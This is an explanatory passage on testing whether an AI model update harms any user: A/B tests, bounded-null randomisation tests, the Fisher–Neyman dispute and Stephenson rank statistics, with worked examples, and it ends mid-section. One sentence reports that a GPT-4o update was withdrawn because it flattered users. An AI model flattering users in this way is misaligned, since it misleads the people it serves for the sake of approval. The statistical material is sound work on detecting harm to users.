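# Testing whether a model update harms any group of users: randomisation tests of a bounded null, and when A/B tests of deployed AI systems cannot support them

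## What does an A/B test of a new model version measure, and what can its average hide?

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns its users to one of two versions of a product and compares outcomes between the two sets of users. Technology companies have long tested app features and search engines this way, and AI developers now test models this way too. Some users keep the current model (the old version), while others get the updated model (the new version). If outcomes look better under the new version, the developer gives it to everyone.

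An A/B test of a new model version nearly always compares two averages. That is enough to judge whether the update helps on the whole, but an average can rise while some users do worse. A developer who wants to say that no user is worse off has to test that claim separately, using a randomisation test of what statisticians call a bounded null hypothesis.

### From a trial on some users to a decision

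*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta A/B tests every update to the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The new version typically gets 10% of traffic, a control group on the old version gets another 10%, and Meta reads the results after one week. It looks mainly at engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the share of the week's measurement periods in which a user engaged, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Meta reports each as a percentage lift, 100 × (average under the new version ÷ average under the old version − 1). Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 had a positive lift on both measures. The other, version 12, raised breadth by 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%.

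The depth measure excludes users who leave entirely because of the new version, so losing light users can raise the figure. The breadth measure counts everyone who leaves this way as a zero.

Random assignment is easy to program. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes how engineers at the social platform RedNote did it when testing a model for AI search. They ran each user's ID through a hash function, which turns the ID into a random-looking number, and sorted users into buckets by its remainder after division. The same ID always gives the same number, so each user stays on one version.

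The measures a developer records depend on the product. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding company Cursor, reports that in A/B testing of an improved coding model, its edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response delay fell by 10.3%. These are all averages. Someone also has to decide whether a rise in each measure is good or bad, which is easy for delay and harder for ratings. For example, users in the A/B test liked the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered them.

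Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rules Spotify uses to recommend whether to ship a change. At least one success metric, which the team hopes to raise, must improve. No guardrail metric may fall by more than a tolerance fixed beforehand, called the non-inferiority margin. Spotify also checks all metrics for deterioration and the experiment for faults, such as a split of users that does not match the planned proportions. An experiment meant to increase music listening might have podcast listening as a guardrail, in case the extra music replaces podcasts. The guardrail can detect such a loss in one metric when another improves, but it can miss harm to some users when others benefit, because each test typically concerns the average effect over all users.

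Some developers cannot run an A/B test of a new model version because they give it to every user at once, which leaves no control group. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026), a paper from Google, says that many companies will not keep some users on an outdated model because of the maintenance cost and the inconsistent product that results.

### Two outcomes for every user, one of them missing

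In an experiment, the developer assigns each unit to a version of the model. A unit is usually a user, but it can also be a conversation, an organisation or a period of time. Unit i would have outcome Yᵢ(1) under the new version and Yᵢ(0) under the old one. These are its potential outcomes, and their difference, τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), is the unit-level effect. Higher outcomes count as better here, so a negative τᵢ means the update harms unit i.

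Suppose six users would rate a model as follows on a five-point scale, and the developer happens to give the new version to A, D and F.

| User | Rating under old version | Rating under new version | Unit-level effect | Version assigned | Rating the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.2 | +0.2 | new | 3.2 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.2 | +0.2 | old | 4.0 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.7 | +0.2 | old | 2.5 |
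| D | 3.6 | 3.8 | +0.2 | new | 3.8 |
| E | 3.1 | 3.3 | +0.2 | old | 3.1 |
| F | 4.4 | 3.4 | −1.0 | new | 3.4 |

The developer sees only the last two columns. User F's rating is a full point lower with the new version, but F's recorded 3.4 is higher than the 3.2 recorded for A, who gained. The developer can't tell from the record that F was harmed, because F never rated the old version, which F would have given 4.4.

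The average effect is the mean of the unit-level effects, which is zero here because the five gains of 0.2 cancel the one loss of 1.0. The developer would estimate it by subtracting the old group's mean (3.20) from the new group's (3.47), which gives +0.27. The estimate differs from zero because of which users happened to be assigned the new version. Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, reviews the classical result that this estimate is right on average. Here, the estimates from all 20 ways of choosing three of the six users for the new version average to the true value of zero. Larger groups reduce the chance error. No experiment of this kind can estimate the spread of the unit-level effects in this way, because the spread depends on both outcomes of the same user and, as Ding points out, nobody observes both.

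### A better average with a tenth of users worse off

An update might raise the scores of 900 out of 1,000 users by 0.2 points each and lower the scores of the other 100 by 1 point each. The gains total 180 points and the losses 100, so the average effect is 80 ÷ 1,000 = 0.08. If the average under the old version was 4.00, a dashboard would show a lift of about 2%, even though a tenth of the users are worse off and each of them lost five times as much as any other user gained. An update that gave every user exactly 0.08 points would produce, on average, the same difference between the two test groups. The developer needs more than the groups' means to tell these updates apart.

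A language model could produce this pattern. Tribbia observes that a new version does not improve equally at every task, and treats the quality a user experiences as an average over tasks, weighted by how much the user does of each. Suppose a new version is 0.2 points better at coding and 1 point worse at fiction, and a user's outcome follows experienced quality. Users who only code gain 0.2 points, and users who only write fiction lose 1. Someone who spends a share w of their use on fiction and the rest on coding sees a change of 0.2 − 1.2w, which is negative when fiction takes up more than a sixth of their use.

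*Beyond ATE* (Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi, 2025) gives another example, a hypothetical interface feature that makes experienced users more productive but drives newcomers away. Tribbia's data are also synthetic, so neither example is evidence of how often real updates help some users and harm others. Every task improves in Tribbia's simulation, though Tribbia concedes that it would be more realistic for some capabilities to improve and others to get worse.

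### Four hypotheses about the effects

A statistical test starts with a null hypothesis, a claim about the update's effects, and checks whether the data would be unlikely if that claim were true. Four such claims are relevant when a developer wants to know whether the update harms users.

| Null hypothesis | In words | In symbols | In the 1,000-user example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp null (Fisher) | The update changes nobody's outcome | τᵢ = 0 for every i | False |
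| Zero-average null (Neyman) | Gains and losses cancel out | (τ₁ + … + τₙ) ÷ n = 0 | False: the average is +0.08 |
| Group-average null | The average effect in group g is not negative | mean of τᵢ over the members of g ≥ 0 | Depends on the group |
| Bounded null | The update harms nobody | τᵢ ≥ 0 for every i | False: 100 users lose |

The sharp and bounded nulls can also use a number other than zero. For example, one can test whether every effect equals 0.1 (a sharp null) or is at least −0.5 (a bounded null).

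Fisher's hypothesis is "sharp" by the statistician Donald Rubin's definition, which Wu and Ding (2018) use in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments*. A null is sharp if, together with the observed data, it determines every missing potential outcome. If the update changes nothing, F's rating under the old version must also have been 3.4. The other three hypotheses don't determine the missing ratings. But hardly anyone believes Fisher's hypothesis to begin with. Jerzy Neyman called it "uninteresting and academic" in 1935, and his complaint has some merit for language models, where an update may change the wording of almost every answer. The claim that an update harms nobody is far more believable, and a developer might actually want to make it.

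If the sharp null of zero effect is true, the other three are true as well. The bounded null implies the group-average null for any group, since numbers that are all at least zero cannot have a negative mean. But the group-average null can be true when the bounded null is false. If the 1,000 users live in ten countries, 100 in each, with ten of the harmed users in every country, then each country's average effect is +0.08 and the group-average null is true for all ten. If instead the harmed users are the fiction writers, and the developer looks at fiction writers as a group, their average effect is −1 and the group-average null is false. The group-average null would be equivalent to the bounded null only if it held for every possible group, including groups of one.

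Neither the zero-average null nor the bounded null implies the other. The six users in the first table have an average effect of zero, but F is worse off, so the bounded null is false. An update that helps everybody satisfies the bounded null, but its average effect is above zero. If both nulls are true, the sharp null is also true, because effects that are all at least zero can average zero only if each of them is zero.

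Economists call a change that hurts nobody and helps at least one person a Pareto improvement. The bounded null is true exactly when the update is a Pareto improvement or has no effect on anyone, so rejecting it means rejecting the claim that the update is a Pareto improvement. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021), the main paper on the method, makes this connection. Harm and benefit here refer only to the outcome that the developer chose to measure. If that outcome is how much users chat, a user who chats more and sleeps less counts as having benefited.

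In that paper, Caughey and colleagues state the bounded null in the opposite direction, as the claim that all effects are at most some bound, often zero. When the bound is zero, rejecting the null means that the treatment raised the outcome of at least one unit. This direction suits one of their examples, chromosome damage from benzene, where a higher outcome is worse. An earlier version, *Beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and Miratrix, 2017), describes both directions and converts one into the other by multiplying every outcome by −1.

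### What a test reports

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines three terms that describe how a test behaves. The p-value is the probability of getting a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were true. The significance level is a cut-off, usually 0.05, that the analyst sets in advance, rejecting the null when the p-value is at or below it. Power is the probability, before the study begins, that the test will reject the null if some particular alternative is true.

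Neyman's test can reject the zero-average null when Fisher's test, run on the same data, fails to reject the sharp null, even though the sharp null implies the zero-average null. Ding simulated 100 units, half of them treated, and redrew the assignment 1,000 times. This happened in 15 of the draws. In a second simulation, with 70 units treated and more variable outcomes under treatment, it happened 62 times. The two tests measure chance variation differently, so a developer should test the hypothesis of interest directly rather than infer the result from a test of another hypothesis.

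### Finding harm and ruling it out

A developer may want to find out whether an update does harm, or to show that it does none. These aims call for different tests, because a test can only give evidence against its null. Schultzberg and colleagues describe rules that include both. The null of a deterioration test is that the average effect is zero or better, so rejecting it is evidence of harm. Failing to reject it proves little, since the experiment may have been too small. The null of a guardrail test is that the average has fallen by at least the non-inferiority margin, so rejecting it is evidence that any fall is smaller than the margin.

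Caughey and colleagues use "non-inferiority" for the null hypothesis that every effect is at least the bound, whereas in Spotify's non-inferiority tests the absence of a meaningful loss is the alternative hypothesis, which the test is meant to establish.

A test of the bounded null starts from the hypothesis that the update makes no user worse off, so rejecting that hypothesis is evidence that at least one user is worse off. Spotify's tests concern averages, so they can miss such harm. In the 1,000-user update, 100 users each lost 1 point, but the average did not fall. With a margin of 0.1 points and enough data, the update would pass the guardrail test, and the deterioration test would have no fall in the average to detect.

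## How can one test the claim that no user is worse off?

One can test this claim with a randomisation test, which compares the result of an experiment with the results that other random assignments would have given. Ronald Fisher described the method in 1935 for testing the sharp null, but if the analyst picks a suitable statistic, the same p-value is also valid for the bounded null that the update harms nobody.

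### Fisher's test, step by step

Fisher's own example was a tea tasting. A colleague claimed to know by taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first, so Fisher proposed eight cups, four made each way, in random order. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so someone who could taste no difference would have a 1 in 70 chance of picking the four milk-first cups. That probability depends only on the random order of the cups, so Fisher needed no theory about tea or tasters to calculate it.

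An A/B test on eight users has the same arithmetic. Suppose a developer picks four of the eight at random for the new version, and the scores come out like this (higher is better):

| Version | Scores | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 11 | 2.75 |
| Old | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 25 | 6.25 |

The new version's users scored 3.5 points lower on average. The developer takes four steps to see how easily chance could produce such a gap.

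1. Assume that the update changes nobody's score. Each user would then have scored the same on the other version, so the recorded scores fill in all eight missing outcomes.
2. Choose a statistic. The difference in means will do. The eight scores add up to 36 however the developer divides them, so the difference is low exactly when the new version's sum is low, and it is enough to keep track of the sum.
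3. Work out that sum for each of the 70 assignments that the developer could have drawn.
4. Count the assignments with a sum of 11 or less. There are two, the actual one and the one that puts the users scoring 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the new version.

The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029, and the developer rejects the sharp null at the 0.05 level. A real A/B test has too many possible assignments to list, so a computer draws a large random sample of them. In one analysis, Caughey and colleagues draw a million, which keeps the standard error of the p-value below about 0.0005.

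### The quarrel over the sharp null

Neyman's attack on the sharp null was part of a bitter quarrel with Fisher, and the two men never reconciled. In 1935 Neyman gave the Royal Statistical Society a paper on field trials that criticised the Latin square, a grid of plots in which each treatment appears once in every row and every column. He thought the usual test for this design would find differences between treatments too often when there were none on average. Fisher replied that he had hoped for a subject "with which the author was fully acquainted".

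Sabbaghi and Rubin (2014), in *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences*, rechecked Neyman's algebra and found that his formula for randomised blocks, the design he preferred, left out a term for how much the treatments' effects differ from one block of land to another. Fisher was the only person in the discussion to point to the faulty equation. Sabbaghi and Rubin also show that the quantities Neyman compared cannot, by themselves, determine how often the test gives a false alarm.

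Fisher and Neyman disagreed about which hypothesis was worth testing. Neyman thought it did not matter whether two crop varieties responded slightly differently to the soil in different places, because he cared about the yield of a whole field. Fisher conceded that Neyman's question might be more important than the one his own test answered. Oscar Kempthorne, a statistician whom Sabbaghi and Rubin quote, later considered Fisher's null better for research into why treatments work differently on different plots, and Neyman's suitable only for technological experiments, such as deciding how to use a particular batch of material.

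That reasoning for testing the average does not carry over to a developer deciding whether to ship an update. A farmer sells the whole crop, so a good plot makes up for a bad one, but one user's better answers do not help another user who gets worse ones. Neyman's null, which concerns the average, is therefore the wrong one for a claim about every user. Fisher's null is too narrow, because a developer who rejects it learns only that the update affected at least one user.

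The statistician Andrew Gelman renewed the objection in *Why it doesn’t make sense in general to form confidence intervals* (2011), writing that Fisher's test "almost never makes sense" because it tests the hypothesis that effects are exactly zero or, worse, identical in every unit. The economist Guido Imbens replied in the comments that the test is a good place to start. If it found little sign of any effect, he would distrust a more elaborate analysis that found a precise one. He also granted that knowing a programme has some effect is of little use to a policy maker who can't tell whether it helps or hurts.

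Two years later, *In which I side with Neyman over Fisher* (Gelman, 2013) was more moderate. It favoured Fisher's null for a pure test but Neyman's for confidence intervals, because Neyman's doesn't require the effect to be the same for everyone. The statistician Stephen Senn objected that Neyman's null is the absurd one, since gains and losses would have to cancel exactly. If two groups of patients have effects that vary but average zero, a new group made up of random patients from each will almost certainly have an average effect other than zero.

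I think both complaints are fair, and the bounded null escapes both of them.

The bounded null allows effects to differ between users and does not require gains and losses to cancel out. Rejecting it is evidence that the update made at least one user worse off.

### Why the same p-value works for the bounded null

*Randomisation inference beyond the sharp null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the main paper on the bounded null, shows that the existing randomisation test can also test the bounded null if the statistic has one of two properties.

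Here z is the list of versions (1 for new, 0 for old), y is the list of outcomes and t(z, y) is the statistic. Multiplication of lists is entry by entry.

- A statistic is effect-increasing if it never falls when new-version users' outcomes rise or old-version users' outcomes fall. In symbols, t(z, y + zη + (1 − z)ξ) ≥ t(z, y) whenever every entry of η is at least 0 and every entry of ξ is at most 0.
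- For the other property, take any possible assignment a and raise the outcomes of the users whom a puts on the new version, by amounts η ≥ 0. A statistic is differential-increasing if this raises it most when a is the assignment in force: t(z, y + aη) − t(z, y) ≤ t(a, y + aη) − t(a, y).

The difference in means is both effect-increasing and differential-increasing. Statistics based on the ranks of the outcomes are typically effect-increasing but are not, in general, differential-increasing.

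Caughey and colleagues point out that Student's t, which divides the difference in means by its estimated standard error, is not effect-increasing. If four new-version users save 6, 7, 8 and 9 minutes of work and four old-version users save 1, 2, 3 and 4, the difference in means is 5 minutes and t is about 5.5. Raising the best new-version user's saving from 9 minutes to 49 triples the difference to 15 but lowers t to about 1.4, because the extreme value inflates the standard error. The absolute difference in means is not effect-increasing either, because it ignores direction.

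Both definitions look for benefit. To look for harm, the analyst multiplies every outcome by −1. With the difference in means, this is the same as counting the assignments whose difference is as low as the observed one or lower, as in the eight-user example.

Theorem 1 of Caughey and colleagues, reversed in this way, has two parts. Let δᵢ be a bound chosen for user i, which may differ between users.

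If the statistic is effect-increasing or differential-increasing, the p-value for the sharp null that τᵢ = δᵢ for every user is also valid for the bounded null that τᵢ ≥ δᵢ for every user. This means that if the bounded null is true, the chance of a p-value of α or less is at most α, for every α between 0 and 1.

(b) Lowering the bounds, so that the null allows more harm, never lowers the p-value if the statistic is differential-increasing, or if it is both effect-increasing and distribution-free. A statistic is distribution-free if its distribution over the possible assignments is the same whatever the outcomes are.

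Part (a) holds for many ways of assigning users, including separate randomisation within blocks of similar users.

The proof of part (a) for an effect-increasing statistic considers each assignment that the developer could have drawn, and compares the difference in means that the test calculates from the recorded scores with the difference that the developer would have seen. If the bound is zero and the null is true, every user does at least as well on the new version as on the old. The calculated difference can be wrong only because of users who would have received a different version under that assignment.

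| Version in the experiment | Version under the other assignment | Score the test uses | Score the user would really have | Error in the test's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | New-version score | New-version score | None |
| Old | Old | Old-version score | Old-version score | None |
| Old | New | Old-version score | New-version score | Too low, or right |
| New | Old | New-version score | Old-version score | Too high, or right |

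Users who move to the new version can only make the test's new-version mean too low, and users who move to the old version can only make its old-version mean too high. Both errors lower the calculated difference. The test therefore counts every assignment that would really have given a difference as low as the observed one, and perhaps some that would not. Its p-value is at least as large as the one the developer would get if they knew every potential outcome.

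The ideal p-value is valid because the actual assignment is a random draw from the list. If the developer could rank all 70 assignments by their true differences, the chance of drawing one from the lowest 5% would be at most 5%. The reported p-value is never smaller than the ideal one, so using it produces false alarms no more often. The same argument applies to a bound other than zero once the analyst fills in the missing outcomes using that bound.

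Filling in at the bound is thus the least favourable case for rejecting the null. Caughey and colleagues illustrate this with a 16-unit example that tests for benefit, so the null is that the treatment helped nobody. When every effect is zero, which is the bound, the p-value is 0.040. It is 0.027 if two units have negative effects and the rest have none, and 0.002 if every effect is −1. If the p-value at the bound is low enough to reject, so is the p-value for every other set of effects that the null allows.

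Differential-increasing statistics need a different proof, which uses the users' true old-version scores. Suppose that in the eight-user example the user who scored 5 had gained 2 points from the update, and that nobody else's score changed. Nobody was harmed, so the low p-value is due to chance. This user would have scored 3 on the old version, so the old-version scores are 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8. The actual new-version group has a sum of 9 on this list, and no other group of four has a sum as low. The p-value from the true old-version scores would be 1/70, half the 2/70 that the developer reports.

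The gain raised the p-value because the user who gained was in the new-version group. Adding 2 points to that user's old-version score raises the actual group's sum from 9 to 11. This is above the sum of 10 for the group of users scoring 1, 2, 3 and 4, which does not include this user. In general, adding the new-version users' gains to their old-version scores raises the difference in means at least as much under the actual assignment as under any other. Assignments whose difference was at least as low as the actual one's stay that way, and others may become so. The test is therefore conservative, meaning that when some users gain, it rejects a true null less often than its significance level allows. The same gains make real harm to other users harder to detect.

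### A bound on the largest harm

A sceptic could say that an update to a product with millions of users is certain to leave somebody slightly worse off, so the bounded null is hardly more believable than the sharp one. The developer would then learn little from rejecting it. The size of the harm is more useful to know, and the developer can put a limit on it by repeating the test with different bounds in the null.

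To test whether every user lost at most c points, the developer adds c to each new-version user's score to fill in what that user would have scored on the old version, and then counts as before.

| Largest loss the null allows (c) | New-version users' scores plus c | Sum | Assignments with a sum this low | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 11 | 2 of 70 | 0.029 |
| 0.99 | 1.99, 2.99, 3.99, 5.99 | 14.96 | 2 of 70 | 0.029 |
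| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 15 | 5 of 70 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5, 7 | 19 | 12 of 70 | 0.171 |
| 7 | 8, 9, 10, 12 | 39 | 70 of 70 | 1 |

The p-value jumps at c = 1 because the adjusted scores of 4 and 6 tie with two of the old-version scores, so three more assignments reach the same sum. The test rejects every allowed loss below 1 point, but not a loss of exactly 1 point. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least one user lost at least 1 point. Statisticians call this procedure inverting the test. The bound is well below the 3.5-point difference in means, as one would expect with eight users.

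Analysts have long inverted randomisation tests to get a confidence interval for a treatment's effect, usually assuming that the effect is the same for everyone. Caughey and colleagues show that, however much effects vary, the same interval covers the largest effect, or the smallest when the test is for harm.

This answers much of Gelman's criticism of inverted tests. Gelman could imagine a treatment with no effect, but not one that adds exactly 5 points to everybody's outcome. Gelman also warned that when a model fits badly, an inverted test can give a very narrow interval, which looks precise, and that with a slightly worse fit the interval is empty. The interval for the smallest effect is never narrow, because it contains every value below its upper limit, by part (b) of the theorem. It is also never empty, because a large enough allowed loss always brings the p-value up to 1, as in the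 last row of the table.

Duchi, Hartog and Sun (2026), in *What's Old Is New*, used the method to look for benefit in a university probability course, where they randomly assigned students to weekly small-group tutorials or ordinary graded homework. For the 66 students in the midterm analysis, they rejected the hypothesis that tutorials raised nobody's score (p = 0.002) and concluded with 95% confidence that at least one student gained 6.78 percentage points or more. The formulas in the appendix add the assumed effect where they should subtract it, and vice versa, so anyone copying the method would need to correct them.

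A conventional regression on the same midterm scores gave a 95% lower bound of 6.84 points for the average effect. The bound on the largest effect is almost the same, because the difference in means responds mainly to the average. If an update raised the average, a test based on the difference in means will therefore almost never find harm, and the developer needs a rank statistic that gives more weight to extreme outcomes.

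Even a rank statistic can fail to find harm. Caughey and colleagues applied one to an experiment in which 164 teachers took a training course and 69 did not. With 90% confidence, the teacher who benefited most gained at least 16.7 points on a test of subject knowledge. But they could conclude only that the smallest effect was at most 23.3 points. Because this bound is above zero, it is no evidence that the course harmed anyone.

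### When the model's answers are random

So far each user has had one fixed score under each version. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same user could ask the same question twice and get a good answer and then a bad one. Suppose a user's score is 3 or 4 with equal chances on the old version, and 3 or 5 with equal chances on the new one. The new version is at least as good by any reasonable standard. Yet if the two scores are drawn independently, there is a one in four chance that the user scores 3 on the new version and 4 on the old. Taken literally, the claim that no user's score falls would therefore be false for almost any update, even one that left the model unchanged.

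A better claim compares each user's whole distribution of outcomes. The new version's distribution stochastically dominates the old one's if, for every score, the user is at least as likely to reach that score with the new version as with the old. The user in the example is equally likely to reach 4 with either version and more likely to reach 5 with the new one, so dominance holds.

Dominance lets us pair the random outcomes so that the new one is never lower than the old one. For each user, we draw a number u uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and take the score at that quantile of each distribution, so a u of 0.5 gives both medians. In the example, this pairs the old version's 3 with the new version's 3, and the old version's 4 with the new version's 5. Each version's scores keep their original distribution, and the bounded null is now true for every user.

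The developer doesn't have to carry out this pairing. An A/B test records only one outcome per user, so its data look the same whether the unseen outcome is paired or independent. Theorem 1 limits the chance of a false alarm to α for every fixed set of values of u, and therefore also on average over them. Rejecting the null then means that, for at least one user, the new version makes some score less likely.

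Engineers can also pair model outputs in practice. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) describes running two Llama models with the same random noise, so that one random draw helps determine each model's next word. This pairing does not guarantee that the better model gives the better answer every time, so it can't replace the pairing in the proof.

Bugni, Canay and Kim (2025), in *Testing Conditional Stochastic Dominance at Target Points*, prove a related result for two independent samples with continuous outcomes. They show that a permutation test, which reshuffles the sample labels, is valid for the null that one population's distribution of outcomes dominates another's. This null compares whole distributions, so it can be true even when some individuals are worse off. If one user falls from 5 to 3 while another rises from 3 to 5, the overall distribution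 stays the same.

The pairing argument holds only if users' outcomes are independent of one another once the developer has assigned the versions. Suppose each version runs on its own servers, and each set of servers has a 10% chance of an outage that ruins the scores of everyone using it. Every user then has the same distribution of outcomes under both versions. But there is a 9% chance that only the new version's servers fail, in which case the test would almost certainly indicate harm. When both sets of servers work or both fail, the test has its usual 5% false alarm rate, so overall it would reject a true null about 13% of the time.

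The test can also report harm too often when every user's expected outcome stays the same or rises. Suppose the old version always saves each user 3 minutes, while the new one saves 2 minutes with probability 0.9 and 13 minutes with probability 0.1. The expected saving rises from 3 to 3.1 minutes. With four users on each version, there is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that all four new-version users save only 2 minutes. The p-value is then 1/70, so a test at the 0.05 level would report harm about two times in three.

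More users do not always solve this problem. Ding shows that in large experiments the variance that the randomisation test assumes for the difference in means, minus the variance that Neyman's method estimates, is approximately

(1/N₀ − 1/N₁)(S₁² − S₀²) + (average effect)²/N,

where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of users on the new and old versions, N is their total, and S₁² and S₀² are the variances of outcomes under each version. If fewer users are on the new version and its outcomes vary more, the first term is negative, and the randomisation test can assume too little chance variation. Suppose that 10% of the users in the experiment get the new version, that it leaves every user's expected outcome unchanged, and that it doubles the standard deviation of outcomes. A test for harm at the 5% level would then reject about 16% of the time, however many users took part. With equal groups the first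 term disappears, and in a large experiment the false-alarm rate would be close to 5%.

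## How can the test find harm to a few users when most gain?

The test can find harm to a few users if its statistic gives most of the weight to the worst outcomes, which the difference in means does not do. A rank statistic that concentrates on the lowest scores can also give lower bounds on how many users the update harmed and by how much.

### Why the usual statistics miss it

Suppose 24 users take part in an A/B test, 12 on each version, and their scores are the whole numbers from 1 to 24.

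| Version | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| New | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 | 13.5 |
| Old | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17 | 11.5 |

The new version's mean score is 2 points higher, but its users have the five lowest scores. About 76% of all possible assignments would give a difference this low or lower, so a test for harm based on the difference in means has a p-value of 0.76.

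The usual alternative, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, replaces each score with its rank and adds up the ranks of the new version's users. Here the scores are already the ranks, so the p-value is the same. Ranking limits the influence of an extreme score, but a difference of one place counts the same at the bottom as in the middle. The seven new-version users at the top therefore outweigh the five at the bottom.

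When an update harms a few users but its average effect is positive, adding users makes a difference-in-means test less likely to report harm, because the estimate gets closer to that average. The earlier update raises the scores of 900 users by 0.2 points and lowers those of 100 by 1 point, for an average effect of +0.08. If half of these 1,000 users got the new version, and scores under the old version followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, a test at the 5% level would report harm in about one experiment in 500, compared with one in 20 if the update changed nothing. The Wilcoxon test has the same problem, because a random new-version user would outscore a random old-version user about 52% of the time.

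### A score that counts the extremes

Caughey and colleagues recommend the Stephenson rank sum, which Stephenson and Ghosh introduced in 1985. The analyst chooses a whole number s of at least 2 and ranks everyone's outcomes together. A user with rank r then gets the score

φ(r) = (r − 1)! ÷ [(s − 1)! × (r − s)!] if r ≥ s, and 0 otherwise.

This is the binomial coefficient "r − 1 choose s − 1". The statistic is the sum of the scores of the new version's users. With eight users and s = 3, the scores are:

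| Rank r | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Stephenson score, s = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 |

The formula gives the number of groups of s users in which the user ranked r has the highest outcome. The other s − 1 members must all rank lower, and there are "r − 1 choose s − 1" ways to pick them. Eight users can form 56 groups of three, and the top-ranked user has the highest outcome in 21 of them. The top two ranks have 64% of the total Stephenson score but only 42% of the total Wilcoxon score. A larger s shifts more weight to the top, while s = 2 gives the scores 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is practically the Wilcoxon test.

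To look for losses, the analyst reverses the signs of the outcomes as before, so that the lowest scorer gets the highest rank. The statistic then counts the groups of s users in which the lowest scorer is on the new version.

In the 24-user example with s = 12, this is true of about 98% of the groups. Another assignment can match that figure only if it also puts all five of the lowest scorers on the new version. Of the 2,704,156 possible assignments, 50,388 do, so the p-value is 0.019. The developer can therefore reject the claim that the update harmed nobody, even though the average went up. The p-value is valid for this claim because the Stephenson statistic is effect-increasing.

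Ratings on a five-point scale produce many ties, which the analyst has to break at random, so the p-value depends partly on chance. Su and Li (2022), in *Treatment Effect Quantiles in Stratified Randomized Experiments and Matched Observational Studies*, show how to bound it. The analyst computes the p-value twice, first ranking all tied old-version users below the tied new-version users, then ranking them above. The p-value from any random tie-breaking lies between these two, and the larger one is itself valid.

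### Choosing s

Caughey and colleagues compared the statistics in simulated experiments with 120 units, half of them treated. Outcomes without treatment had a standard deviation of 1, and the effects varied around a chosen average. They tested the null hypothesis that the treatment benefited nobody, using a significance level of 0.1. When the average effect was zero or negative, the difference in means and the Wilcoxon test had almost no power to detect that some units benefited. The Stephenson test could detect this, and its power rose with s when the average was negative. The simulated distributions are symmetric, so the same results apply to detecting harm when the average effect is zero or positive.

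In the simulations, the test lost power with a very large s when effects varied little and the average effect was in the direction under test, because most units then carry useful evidence but the statistic uses few of them.

A very large s also makes the test sensitive to outliers. Caughey and colleagues gave one unit an outcome of 10 with or without treatment, and tests with a very large s lost much of their power. In a test for harm, the equivalent is a user who gives terrible ratings to both versions. If that user is on the old version, the lowest rating in every group that includes them comes from an old-version user. With 120 users, any one user belongs to a twelfth of the groups of s users when s = 10, but to half of them when s = 60.

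Caughey and colleagues suggest s = 10 as a good general choice. They also cite Conover and Salsburg, who found that the best value is 5 or 6 when only a small fraction of units respond to treatment.

A large A/B test may need a larger s than these small simulations suggest. In the 1,000-user update, about 50 of the 500 users on the new version are harmed. Suppose old-version scores vary so little that anyone who loses a point falls to the bottom. A random group of ten includes at least one of these 50 users 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In the other groups, the lowest scorer is usually on the old version, because old-version users missed the 0.2-point gain. The new version's total may therefore be close to the half expected by chance. A random group of 30 includes a harmed new-version user 79% of the time, so s = 30 would detect the harm easily.

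No choice of s helps much if the harmed users don't rank near the bottom. If old-version scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, many users who lose a point still rank in the middle. The test with s = 10 would then reject about as often as if the update had changed nothing.

### How many users lost, and how much?

A developer who has rejected the bounded null will want to know whether the update harmed one user or a tenth of them.

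Caughey and colleagues extend the test to hypotheses about quantiles of the unit-level effects, meaning the effects sorted by size. For harm, such a hypothesis says that at most k users lose more than c points. With k = 0 it is the bounded null again. Many different patterns of effects satisfy this hypothesis, and the test has to allow for the one that makes the data look least surprising. The analyst finds it as follows:

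1. Take the k users on the new version with the lowest scores. Assume that they suffered unlimited losses, so that on the old version they would have outscored everyone else.
2. Assume that all other new-version users lost exactly c points, and add c to their scores.
3. Leave the old-version users' scores as they are.
4. Multiply these filled-in scores by −1, rank them and calculate the Stephenson statistic, t(k, c).

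The p-value is G(t(k, c)), where G(x) is the probability that a random assignment gives a statistic of x or more.

Under the null, k users can lose any amount. The users who score lowest on the new version contribute most to the statistic, so assuming they are those k users lowers the statistic as far as the null allows and makes the p-value as large as possible.

This shortcut depends on ranks, which always run from 1 to the number of users. If the assignment is exchangeable, G is therefore the same whatever values are filled in for the missing scores. With most other statistics, G would change with those values, and finding the worst case could take an impractical amount of computing.

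For the 24 users, setting c to zero gives these results:

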